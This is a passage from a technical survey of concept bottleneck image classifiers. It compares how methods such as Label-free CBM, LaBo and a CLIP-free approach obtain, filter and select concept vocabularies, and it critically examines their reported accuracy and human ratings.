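| CLIP's scores for "striped" | 5 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | | |
| Output A | 5 | 1, 1, −3, −2, −2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Output B | 2 | 4, −1, −1, −2, −2 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Output A is highest for the zebra image and erratic on the others, which barely lowers its similarity under cos cubed. Output B is highest for the wrong image, and its similarity drops to 0.12.

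Oikarinen and colleagues checked the measure on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each output stands for a known ImageNet class. With each similarity function, they compared every output's activations with CLIP's scores to choose a class name for that output. On ImageNet's validation images, the chosen name was correct for 87.4% of the outputs with cos cubed and 15.9% with plain cosine. An existing function, SoftWPMI, reached 95.0%, but it is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot train a projection with it.

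After training, the method's fifth filter drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, which Oikarinen and colleagues chose by hand. For CIFAR-10 this removed "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel", but kept "four wheels". The filter barely affects accuracy; on ImageNet, leaving it out added 82 concepts and changed accuracy by 0.01 points. It is meant to keep misleading names out of the explanations, but it measures agreement with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP scores wrongly in a consistent way can pass.

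The finished ImageNet model has a ResNet-50 backbone and reaches 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.35% for a sparse layer without concepts. The concepts helped on Places365, where the CBM reached 43.7% and the sparse layer 38.5%.

To test whether the outputs match their names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 concepts. The workers rated the match at 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for the ResNet's own features, which were named by an automatic method that also relies on CLIP. The ratings cover only the top-scoring images, which cubing favours, so they give little evidence about the middling scores that most images get.

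### Class names in place of CLIP

The method of Sammani and colleagues starts from a complete classifier, including its final layer, and a sentence encoder that has never processed an image. The encoder turns "an image of a goldfish" into a vector of 384 numbers, and does the same for every other class name. A small three-layer network then maps the image embedding z to a vector z̃ in this text space. Only this network trains. With uᵢ now standing for the text vector of class i and oᵢ for the probability that the original classifier gives that class, the loss for one image is

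−Σᵢ oᵢ log [ exp(z̃ · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(z̃ · uⱼ) ]

where all vectors have length one. The loss falls as the ranking of classes by text similarity approaches the classifier's own. It uses no true labels, since the classifier's predictions replace them. A zebra image ends up near the vector for "zebra", and, if the sentence encoder places "striped" close to "zebra", near "striped" as well.

Sammani and colleagues say that this preserves the classifier's distribution over classes, but the formula as printed cannot fully do so. It has no scaling factor like CLIP's τ, so with 1,000 classes and cosines between −1 and 1, no class can get a probability above about 0.7%. Unless the code includes such a factor, the method can preserve the order of the classes but not the confidence. It does preserve the top choice, as replacing the final layer with class-name vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy by about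 0.2 points on average across 40 classifiers.

Building the CBM then takes no further training. The sentence encoder embeds the concept names, by default 20,000 common English words minus those too close to a class name, to give the bank C. If U is the matrix of class-name vectors, the concept scores are Cz̃ and the label predictor's weights are UCᵀ, the cosines between class names and concept names. The class outputs are

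UCᵀCz̃

A weight therefore measures how similar two pieces of text are, regardless of whether the concept helps distinguish the class in photographs. As defined, the label predictor is also dense, with a weight for every word in every class. The table lists ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Image classifier | Original | CLIP-free CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
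| DINOv2-B | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5 | 86.4 |

Sammani and colleagues report that these models outperform CBMs based on CLIP. With a ResNet-50, the best CLIP-based CBM in their comparison reaches 72.9%. With a ViT-B/16, however, the best one reaches 79.5%, slightly more than the 79.3% in the table, and the new models beat it only when their ViT-B/16 had better training or extra data. The larger leads come from stronger image classifiers, all of which were trained on ImageNet's labels. Label-free CBM is a closer comparison because it uses a ResNet-50 with the same original accuracy. It reaches 74.1% with a dense label predictor, so doing without CLIP does not improve accuracy there.

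Sammani and colleagues say that their ResNet-50 model used 400 times fewer images than CLIP, but the factor is about 310 (1.28 million images in ImageNet against CLIP's 400 million). The comparison also leaves out the sentence encoder's training data, which was more than a billion pairs of texts. The ConvNeXtV2 model that gave the best result had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. The method does, however, remove the need for captioned images.

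### What each method inherits

Text2Concept and Label-free CBM both take the meaning of a concept from CLIP, so if CLIP's text encoder has a poor vector for "blue-whitish veil", neither method can repair it. The two methods differ in how errors on the image side carry over. Words written in a picture are known to mislead CLIP, and Sammani and colleagues warn that such biases can pass to a model that imitates it. This can happen only if the backbone detects the cause of the error, so an image model that can barely tell digits apart is unlikely to copy mistakes about lettering. Errors tied to features the backbone detects well are more dangerous. If CLIP inflates the "curved beak" scores of wading birds, a projection can learn to detect wading birds instead and still have excellent similarity to CLIP.

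Oikarinen and colleagues therefore expect their method to work best where CLIP does, and they recommend using human concept labels, when available, in fields such as medicine. Some later CBMs use labels from object detectors instead.

The CLIP-free method depends on the classifier's list of classes. If the classifier gives two zebra photographs the same probabilities, the loss is lowest when both have the same z̃, even if mud hides the stripes in one. The score for "striped" then follows from the predicted class. A curlew whose beak is hidden in the grass could score high on "curved beak" if the classifier recognises the bird, which defeats the purpose of checking the concept.

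A short class list makes this worse. The loss depends on z̃ only through its cosines with the class names. A thousand names can span all 384 dimensions of the text space, but the ten classes of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, span ten at most. Training therefore leaves the rest of z̃, and much of every concept score, almost unconstrained. The CBM for EuroSAT still reaches 94.2% because class accuracy depends mostly on the part of z̃ that training constrains.

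Moayeri and colleagues tested a related design. They trained the linear map to classify ImageNet images against CLIP's vectors for the class names. This map did about 5% better than one trained to match CLIP's image embeddings on tasks close to ImageNet, and about 11% worse on unrelated tasks, such as those involving textures, shapes and hair colour. The evidence is indirect because they used true labels, which carry less information than a classifier's full probabilities.

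Sammani and colleagues' test on water birds and land birds supports the same conclusion. With only those two names as classes, five of their CBMs classified 53% to 54% of 140 images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute this to the models judging birds by the background. But the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has no class called "waterbird" or "landbird", so the missing vocabulary may explain the result equally well. Ambiguous class names also cause errors. The class "drake", a male duck, produced the concepts "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the sentence encoder associates the word with the musician. According to Sammani and colleagues, such words contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and a concept list written for ImageNet reduces the problem.

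A longer class list should help, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) train a small network to turn the text vector of each class name into the classifier's weight vector for that class. The method requires no images, and it can convert any other word into a direction in the image model's own space. Weights for the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K gave better results than those for the usual 1,000, despite being noisier. The tests covered image retrieval and classification from class names, so it remains unknown whether the resulting directions make good concept scores.

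*AnyBottle* forms its directions without CLIP or the class names. It finds candidates in the backbone's own space using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites embeddings as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It names the directions last, so the vocabulary doesn't limit which ones the bank can contain, but someone still has to establish what each one means.

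## Where the candidate concepts come from

Almost every method described so far needs a list of concept names before it can compute a vector. Tapli and colleagues call such methods top-down, in contrast to bottom-up methods, which extract candidates from the images, for example with an object detector. In a top-down method, an expert can supply the list (a haematologist could name the cell features that matter), and the list can include context and abstract relations that no image region shows. But a listed concept may not be true of the class or visible in a photograph.

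### Lists written by experts

Each CUB attribute names a body part, a property and a value, as in "has wing color:blue" or "has head pattern:spotted". Few image captions use this format, which is presumably why *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) translated the attributes into natural language before adding them to a text-derived bank.

The eight concepts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for HAM10000 come from Derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions labelled with the signs that dermatologists look for. In the label predictor, blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, and typical networks and regular streaks towards a benign lesion, in line with medical knowledge. The predictor's area under the ROC curve was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On ISIC, a second lesion collection, the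 figures with the same concepts were 0.736 and 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original, which is fair only for HAM10000. The backbone had been trained on HAM10000 but not on ISIC, so eight concepts may have been enough for HAM10000 mainly because the backbone's embeddings already separated its diagnoses.

Most tasks have no ready-made list of concepts, and a list that suits people may not suit CLIP. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers built on CLIP's scores for two sets of 312 bird attributes. Accuracy was 52.6% with the CUB attributes and 65.2% with attributes from GPT-3. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-3, because the paper used the class labels to select GPT-3's 312 attributes from a larger pool but used the CUB list whole.

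### The knowledge graph ConceptNet

ConceptNet is a public collection of everyday facts, each linking two terms by a named relation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up every class name and keep the terms linked to it by one of five relations. HasA gives "whiskers" and "sharp claws" for "cat", IsA gives "animal" and "canine" for "dog", and PartOf gives "bumper" and "roof" for "truck". HasProperty adds qualities, and MadeOf adds materials. Pooling the terms over all classes gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes in which the task was to recognise 20 objects. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.3% when the ConceptNet terms replaced the 170 concepts learned from example images.

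The lookup works best for short, common words. To use ConceptNet on ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues had to split "great white shark" into three words and collect terms for each word separately, so some of the terms are unrelated to sharks.

### Asking a language model

To get candidate concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues sent GPT-3 three requests per class. One asked for "the most important features for recognizing something as a" given class, another for "the things most commonly seen around" the class, and the third for its superclasses. Each request included two worked examples to set the format, such as a list for "goldfish" that contains "orange fins". Asked for the features of "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed flippers, a wet suit and a diving tank. They ran each request twice and pooled the answers, which gave 177 raw candidates for CIFAR-10 and 9,087 for ImageNet.

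The request about surroundings probably produced "a gas station", "a road" and "the sea" in the CIFAR-10 list. A road is reasonable evidence for a car, but a label predictor that relies on it may fail on a car parked on a beach. For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the request about important features.

LaBo, the system in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), collects prose instead of lists. Five templates prompt GPT-3 to describe what a class looks like and its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents. T5, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 500 sentences split by hand, then extracts the concepts from each sentence and drops the class name. For example, it reduces "The hen is brown and has a white chest" to "brown" and "white chest".

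When a phrase still contains a class name after this step, LaBo replaces the name with a general term. For example, "the orange dahlia" becomes "the flower" in "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow". If the words of a class name appear in a different order, as in "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake, LaBo deletes the phrase. The finished bank has 50 concepts per class by default.

A language model that describes one class at a time may leave out what separates that class from similar ones. Whiskers, for example, don't distinguish an otter from a seal. Yan and colleagues therefore also use batch prompts. CIFAR-100's classes come in groups of five, and they name all five members of a group (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale for aquatic mammals) and ask which visual features distinguish them in a photo. With banks of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, the accuracies from ChatGPT's answers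 to batch prompts were within one percentage point of those from GPT-3's answers to single-class prompts. Batch prompts brought no clear gain, although the two sets of answers also came from different language models.

The wording of a single-class prompt made little difference as long as the request was sensible. With eight attributes on CUB, requests for "useful", "helpful" and "distinctive" visual features gave accuracies between 30.4% and 32.7%. Accuracy was still 19.6% with a request for "useless" features, but only 5.9% with a request for random ones.

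Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the body parts, colours and part shapes of birds and systematically combined the answers into 440 attributes, such as "red round wings" and "green webbed legs". With 32 attributes, this grid reached 47.5% accuracy on CUB, while GPT-3's free descriptions reached 60.3%. The grid leaves out patterns such as bars and spots and cannot describe two colours on one part, although both matter for telling birds apart.

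### Starting from documents

A language model writing from memory can leave things out or make them up. Two methods give it documents to work from.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built KnoBo for chest X-rays and skin lesions. It starts with the class names as search queries:

1. Retrieve documents that match each query from a medical collection.
2. Have a language model propose concepts based on those documents.
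3. Add the concepts to the bank and use them as the next queries.
4. Repeat until the bank has the planned size.

The concepts KnoBo draws from the documents are questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). A language model reads the clinical reports that accompany a separate set of images and decides for each image whether the answer is yes. A logistic regression then learns to predict that answer from the image embedding, which gives the direction for the concept. KnoBo uses this direction as the concept vector instead of the text embedding of the question.

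Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on datasets they built so that a misleading association in the training images is reversed in the test images. For example, one diagnosis comes mostly from one hospital or one sex in the training images. On these datasets, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned networks by 32.4% on average. The document-based concepts are only one possible reason, because KnoBo also pushes each weight of the label predictor towards the sign that a language model gives for it. A comparison of five document sources is more informative about the concepts. PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, gave the most diverse concepts and the best predictions.

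*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a similar idea to ordinary images. It first gathers descriptions of each class from online reference works and specialist websites, then gives them to GPT-3.5-Turbo with the instruction "Based on the knowledge below, describe what the [class name] looks like". To measure the effect, the paper had GPT-4o judge whether the concepts that CLIP scored highest for each test image were relevant to that image. The share of relevant concepts rose on all six datasets. It rose from 10% to 41% on a set of skin diseases, about which a general language model probably has the least information, but only from 32% to 36% on CUB. GPT-4o judged relevance to the image, so a vague concept that fits many images would also count as a success.

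### General vocabularies

The simplest concept list is a general vocabulary that does not depend on the task, such as the 20,000 common English words of Sammani and colleagues or SpLiCE's vocabulary from image captions. Such a list requires no prompts and contains no invented descriptions. However, single words cannot express combinations such as "black cap" or "white wing bars", which a birdwatcher would look for.

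Sammani and colleagues used four image classifiers to compare general vocabularies with lists written by a language model. ImageNet accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with the general vocabularies, for example 79.3% against 76.4% with a ViT-B/16. The researchers attribute the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations in the generated lists. Size could also explain it, since the ImageNet bank of Oikarinen and colleagues has only 4,505 concepts. The method may contribute too, because it computes class outputs as UCᵀCz̃ without training a label predictor. If the concept vectors cover all directions evenly, CᵀC is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the outputs reproduce those of the classifier without the bottleneck. A broad vocabulary may come closer to this than a list about ImageNet objects, even if its words describe the images no better.

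### Accuracy and human ratings by source

Oikarinen and colleagues compared concept lists from GPT-3 and ConceptNet, using the same filters and training for both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40 | 86.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13 | 63.62 |
| CUB | 74.31 | 2.19 |
| Places365 | 43.68 | 42.49 |
| ImageNet | 71.95 | 71.52 |

On four of the datasets, the source of the concepts hardly affects accuracy. On CUB, ConceptNet gives an accuracy of only 2.19% because it has no entries for names such as "Groove billed Ani". The lookup probably returned so few concepts that the bank was nearly empty. Irrelevant concepts are unlikely to explain accuracy this low, since Tapli and colleagues got high accuracy even from random strings.

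Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for LaBo, replacing GPT-3's descriptions with concepts extracted from Wikipedia sentences and from definitions in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for different numbers of training images per class.

| Source | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51.09 | 62.94 | 72.60 | 83.97 |
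| Wikipedia | 48.76 | 63.00 | 73.07 | 84.07 |
| WordNet | 49.37 | 64.10 | 73.35 | 83.93 |

GPT-3's concepts help when there is one image per class. With more images, the human-written text does about as well or slightly better.

On ImageNet, crowd workers nevertheless rated GPT-3's concepts above those from WordNet or Wikipedia. Workers saw each concept with ten photographs of its class and selected the photographs it described. The share they selected is the concept's factuality. Groundability is the share they selected from the ten photographs that CLIP scored highest for the concept. GPT-3's concepts scored significantly higher on both measures, and workers marked fewer of them as invalid.

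A plot of the text embeddings suggests why accuracy and ratings don't match. The WordNet and Wikipedia concepts overlapped more with the class names, so they mostly restated the name instead of describing the object. Restating the name helps the classifier but gives a reader little information.

Even GPT-3's concepts received low ratings, averaging 24.0% for factuality and 14.1% for groundability over LaBo's eleven datasets. Factuality understates how many concepts are true, since a correct feature may be out of view or too small to recognise in a CIFAR image. Low groundability is harder to excuse, because it means that workers did not see the concept in most of the images that scored highest for it.

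### Recurring faults

LaBo's published examples show the three concepts with the largest weights for each class, and many of these concepts are not visual. The arctic tern's list includes the countries where it breeds. The list for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, includes "generally not painful", and the list for the frog in CIFAR-10 includes "croak". The text encoder still returns a vector for each of these phrases. The vector for "croak" probably lies near captions of frog photographs, so its score can help identify frogs even though croaking is not visible in a photograph. Workers marked 4.8% of LaBo's concepts as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. For flowers, GPT-3 supplied largely non-visual knowledge, such as botanical families and scientific names. With one training image per class, the flower dataset was also the only one of the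 eleven on which LaBo did worse than a linear probe (82.1% against 88.1%).

A scientific name is also a class name. Raw lists often contain more obvious ones. GPT-3's candidates for CIFAR-10 included "a cat", "a plane" and "cars", and when Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car". Such an explanation only restates the predicted class. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards every candidate that contains a class name, but string matching cannot catch "a plane" for "airplane" or a Latin name.

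Omissions are harder to notice than bad entries. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues misclassified a barn spider as a European garden spider, which they attribute to a missing concept. They also note that the fine patterns separating two species of snake may be difficult to put into words. Concept lists also vary because a language model's output varies from run to run. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five vocabularies for CIFAR-100 with the same procedure and found that they overlapped only moderately in meaning and differed in wording and level of detail. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, accuracy changed by only 0.06 points, but the explanations for the same images sometimes used quite different concepts. They recommend having an expert work with the language model where specialist knowledge matters.

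It is difficult to count the facts a language model invented by looking at a trained bottleneck model's top concepts, because a concept that is wrong for one class may be a correct description of another that was given weight by mistake. LaBo's top concepts for the horned lark include both a white horn and a black horn on each side of the head, which cannot both be right. But its top concepts for "horse" in CIFAR-10 include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about trucks. Those for the Barberton daisy include the scientific name of the dandelion, another class in the flower dataset.

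Ambiguous words can cause errors in both the language model and the text encoder. GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower "bird of paradise" and a bishop when asked about the dahlia variety "bishop of llandaff". Yang and colleagues reduced such errors by adding the word "flower" after each class name. They report that GPT-3 still described the computer device for the class "mouse", which they say refers to the animal in ImageNet. But ImageNet's "mouse" class is the device, and the animal is a class in CIFAR-100.

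Better prompts do not help when the text encoder makes the mistake. In Sammani and colleagues' example, the encoder linked the duck "drake" to the musician when it compared the class name with a fixed word list, without any generated descriptions. "Duck" was also among the top concepts, so the encoder had mixed the two senses. For the parrot "african grey", the top concepts included "ethiopian", "tanzania", "purple" and "blue", because the encoder treated the name as a place and a colour. Concept names can be ambiguous in the same way. The "crown" of a bird is the top of its head, but most captions with that word are probably about kings and jewellery.

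### Whether newer language models help

The concept lists behind most of these examples date from 2022 and 2023, and language models have improved greatly since. Few studies have directly tested whether newer models write better concept banks. Yang and colleagues provided an early hint by running LaBo with GPT-3 models of different sizes. With one training image per class, ImageNet accuracy was 43.1% for the smallest model (2.7 billion parameters) and 51.1% for the largest (175 billion). With all the training images, both reached 84.0%. Accuracy on a large dataset would therefore be a poor test of whether a newer model writes better concepts.

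*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* generated concepts with GPT-4o, using a simpler prompt than Oikarinen and colleagues did. It still pruned its concept lists by hand, for example to remove concepts describing the background. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, automatic filters cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5, removing about a third of the generated candidates because they were too long, repetitive or otherwise unsuitable.

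The clearest figures on invented concepts come from law. *DecompressionLM* (2026) had 21 language models produce legal concepts and found that, on average, 27.8% of them did not occur in a collection of legal texts. The average was 15.3% for the top five models and 34.9% for the bottom five. Models that ranked higher on a general benchmark tended to invent fewer concepts (the rank correlation was 0.57, with a wide confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.81), which suggests that better models would also invent fewer visual concepts. But several of the models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the test only checked whether a concept exists. A phrase such as "white horn on each side" could pass a similar check and still be wrong for the bird it describes.

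## Filtering the candidates and selecting a subset

A raw list of candidate concepts is long and contains class names, synonyms and things that no training image shows. Oikarinen and colleagues shorten it with five fixed rules. Other methods search for a small set of concepts that work well together, mostly by using the training images and their labels.

### Five filters

The filters run in this order:

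1. Delete any concept longer than 30 characters.
2. Delete any concept whose cosine similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85.
3. Delete any concept whose similarity to a concept already in the list exceeds 0.9.
4. Delete any concept that CLIP hardly detects in the training images, meaning that the average of its five highest scores is below a cut-off.
5. After training the projection, delete any concept whose output has a similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45.

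Filters 2 and 3 combine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder trained only on text. Only the fourth cut-off changes between datasets. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. It varies because CLIP gives lower scores on CIFAR's tiny images and the highest scores tend to rise with dataset size.

The table follows the CIFAR-10 list through the filters.

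| Filter | Deleted concepts | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 177 |
| Length | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" and two others | 174 |
| Similar to a class | "cars", "car", "a car", "vehicle", "a plane", "a horse", "a deer", "a cat", "truck driver", "animal" | 164 |
| Similar to a concept | "4 wheels", "the ocean", "a street", "large, bulging eyes" and six others | 154 |
| Weak CLIP scores | "legs", "long legs", "passengers", "a mechanic", "windows all around", "a bit", "several seats inside" | 147 |
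| Poor projection | "a wheel", "a bed" and three others | 142 |

Most of these deletions are sensible, but some remove useful concepts. "Animal" was removed because it is too close to "dog", although it separates the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes. "Large, bulging eyes" was removed as a duplicate of "large eyes", although bulging eyes would help identify frogs. The fourth filter removed "legs", even though the dataset includes horses and deer. CLIP probably scores legs weakly at 32 by 32 pixels, and a single cosine cut-off for all concepts is crude.

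To measure the effect on accuracy, Oikarinen and colleagues switched off one filter at a time. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Filters used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.26 | 142 | 71.89 | 4,380 |
| All but length | 86.55 | 146 | 71.88 | 5,347 |
| All but similarity to classes | 86.74 | 148 | 71.93 | 4,671 |
| All but similarity to concepts | 86.42 | 151 | 70.90 | 6,515 |
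| All but CLIP scores | 86.41 | 147 | 71.92 | 4,478 |
| All but projection | 86.33 | 147 | 71.88 | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56 | 177 | not trained | 9,087 |

Removing the filters hardly changes accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy is slightly higher with no filters at all. The largest gain comes from keeping concepts that resemble class names, because such concepts predict the class well. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped visibly only when near-duplicates stayed in the list. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the optimiser found a poor solution with so many concepts, and they could not make that model as sparse as the others. The completely unfiltered ImageNet list needed more memory than they had.

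The filters are meant to make the model easier to read and reduce the computation needed to train it, and Oikarinen and colleagues expected them to lower accuracy slightly. They chose the cut-offs by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations. The evidence that filtering improves readability is a comparison of the weights for one class, "automobile". With filters, concepts such as "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" replaced the variants of "car" among the highest weights, and "a bed" lost its small positive weight.

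### Selecting concepts for each class

Filters can leave thousands of concepts, and they do not check whether the survivors complement one another. LaBo, the system of Yang and colleagues, fixes the size of the bank in advance. For each class it selects k concepts, 50 by default, from the candidates that GPT-3 wrote for that class. If V is the set of candidates and A the selected subset, LaBo looks for the A with the highest value of

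F(A) = α Σ_{c in A} D(c) + β Σ_{v in V} max_{c in A} cos(v, c)

where α and β are tuned weights, unrelated to the α of the elastic net.

D(c) measures discriminability. LaBo averages the dot product of concept c with the training images of each class, then divides each average by the sum over all N classes. This gives shares p₁ to p_N that add up to one, and

D(c) = Σ p_y log p_y

is their negative entropy. It is zero if one class has the entire share and falls to −log N if all classes have equal shares. CLIP's scores vary so little that real values of D lie close together. With two classes and average scores of 0.25 and 0.20, for example, D is −0.687, compared with −0.693 for equal scores. The formula also does not depend on which class the concept is for, so a phrase that GPT-3 wrote about curlews gets a high value even if CLIP matches it mainly with herons.

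The second sum measures coverage. It adds up each candidate's cosine similarity to the closest selected concept, so it is high when every candidate is similar to at least one concept in A.

There are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 concepts from 500, too many to compare. LaBo therefore builds A greedily, starting with an empty set and always adding the concept that raises F most. This is near-optimal if F is monotone, meaning that adding a concept never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a concept raises F by at most as much when added to a larger set as when added to a smaller one inside it.

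Let F* be the best value that any k concepts can reach. Adding all k of them to the current set A would raise its value to at least F*. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one alone must sum to at least F* − F(A), so at least one concept gains (F* − F(A))/k or more. The greedy step gains at least as much, so it closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 63% of the best value.

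Yang and colleagues call F monotone, but adding a concept can lower F as printed because D(c) is never positive. Adding log N to every D(c) fixes this. Every complete selection has k concepts, so the change raises all of their values equally and the best selection stays the same. The guarantee then applies to the shifted function, but it does not cover the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

As an invented example, suppose LaBo must pick two of four candidate concepts for the class "curlew", with α set to 5 and β to 1. The shares of curlew, woodpecker and heron are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for "long curved beak", 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2 for "down-curved bill", 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for "streaked brown feathers", and equal for "two wings". The cosine similarity between the beak and bill concepts is 0.9. Each of these two has a similarity of 0.4 to the feathers concept and 0.3 to the wings concept, and the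 similarity between feathers and wings is 0.6.

| Candidate | D(c) + log 3 | Coverage alone | First-step gain | Coverage added after "long curved beak" | Second-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long curved beak | 0.148 | 2.6 | 3.3 | | |
| down-curved bill | 0.101 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| streaked brown feathers | 0.069 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| two wings | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

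The first step selects the beak. The bill would have come second, but adding the beak to the set reduces the bill's coverage from 2.6 to 0.1, so the second step selects the feathers. Using discriminability alone would have selected the beak and the bill, which mean the same thing, while using coverage alone could not have decided between the feathers and the uninformative wings.

Yang and colleagues compared the full criterion with simpler ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over eleven datasets, for different numbers of training images per class.

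| Selection | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24 | 70.42 | 78.29 | 85.06 |
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.59 | 67.17 | 77.32 | 84.88 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 70.82 | 78.90 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 70.93 | 77.90 | 85.31 |
| Both | 63.03 | 71.88 | 79.10 | 85.71 |

The full criterion beats random choice by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by less than 0.7 points with all the images. Some of this advantage may come from tuning α and β for each dataset, since random choice has no parameters to tune. Choosing the concepts most similar to the class does worse than choosing at random, probably because the top phrases repeat one another or fit many classes equally well.

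On average, LaBo's selection improved accuracy but made the scores correspond less well to the concept names. Compared with random choice, it raised factuality slightly, from 22.8% to 24.0%, but lowered groundability, which measures whether human raters see the concept in CLIP's top images, from 22.5% to 14.1%. Yang and colleagues explain that the selection criterion favours varied and specific concepts, which CLIP has more trouble recognising. On ImageNet alone, selection improved both ratings.

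### Searching for one small set

LaBo needs at least one concept per class, and its default setting gives 10,000 concepts for CUB. Yan and colleagues instead search for K concepts that all the classes share, such as 32 for the 200 bird species. Their method first learns which directions the task needs and then looks for words close to them:

1. Create K vectors in CLIP's embedding space and a linear classifier that uses their scores. Train both to predict the labels, with no requirement that a vector correspond to a word.
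2. During this training, penalise vectors that move away from the region that the text embeddings occupy.
3. Go through the trained vectors in order and replace each by the candidate concept with the highest cosine similarity that is still unused.
4. Discard the learned vectors and the classifier, and train a new linear label predictor on CLIP's scores for the K chosen concepts.

The penalty in the second step is the Mahalanobis distance. For a learned vector e, it is

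√( (e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the candidates' text embeddings and S their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance measures deviations relative to that variation. If text embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, moving 0.5 along the first costs 0.5, while the same move along the second costs 5. The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times this penalty.

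A penalty like this is needed because classification alone does not determine the individual vectors. When scores are dot products and the classifier is linear, the K vectors can be replaced with other mixtures of them, and adjusting the classifier's weights to match gives identical predictions, even though the words nearest to the new vectors could be quite different. The penalty narrows the choice, but it draws vectors towards the mean of all candidates rather than towards any particular one, so a vector can have a low penalty and still be far from every available concept.

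Yan and colleagues compared their search with four simpler selection methods. K-means groups the text embeddings into K clusters and takes the concept nearest each centre. The SVD method takes the concepts closest to the main directions in which the text embeddings vary. The similarity method takes the concepts with the highest average score over all images. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Selector | CUB, 8 concepts | CUB, 32 concepts | CIFAR-100, 8 concepts | CIFAR-100, 32 concepts |
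|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 16.83 | 32.76 | 25.39 | 64.41 |
| Random | 7.02 | 40.58 | 28.07 | 64.34 |
| SVD | 6.52 | 35.83 | 29.06 | 64.99 |
| Similarity | 4.73 | 18.00 | 26.75 | 62.79 |
| Learned search | 31.67 | 60.27 | 34.77 | 66.30 |

On CUB, the search does far better than K-means and SVD. Those methods select concepts whose texts differ from one another, but two very different phrases can both be useless for telling birds apart. The search uses the labels, so it selects concepts that help distinguish the birds. On CIFAR-100 with 32 concepts, it beats random selection by only two points, which suggests that almost any varied set is good enough when the classes are as different as a whale and a bicycle.

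The penalty contributed less to accuracy than the learned vectors did. On CUB with 32 concepts, it raised accuracy from 55.88% to 60.27%. With 8 and 16 concepts, accuracy was about 0.7 to 0.9 points higher without it. The 31.67% in the table comes from a search without the penalty. Yan and colleagues tuned λ for each case and allowed it to be zero.

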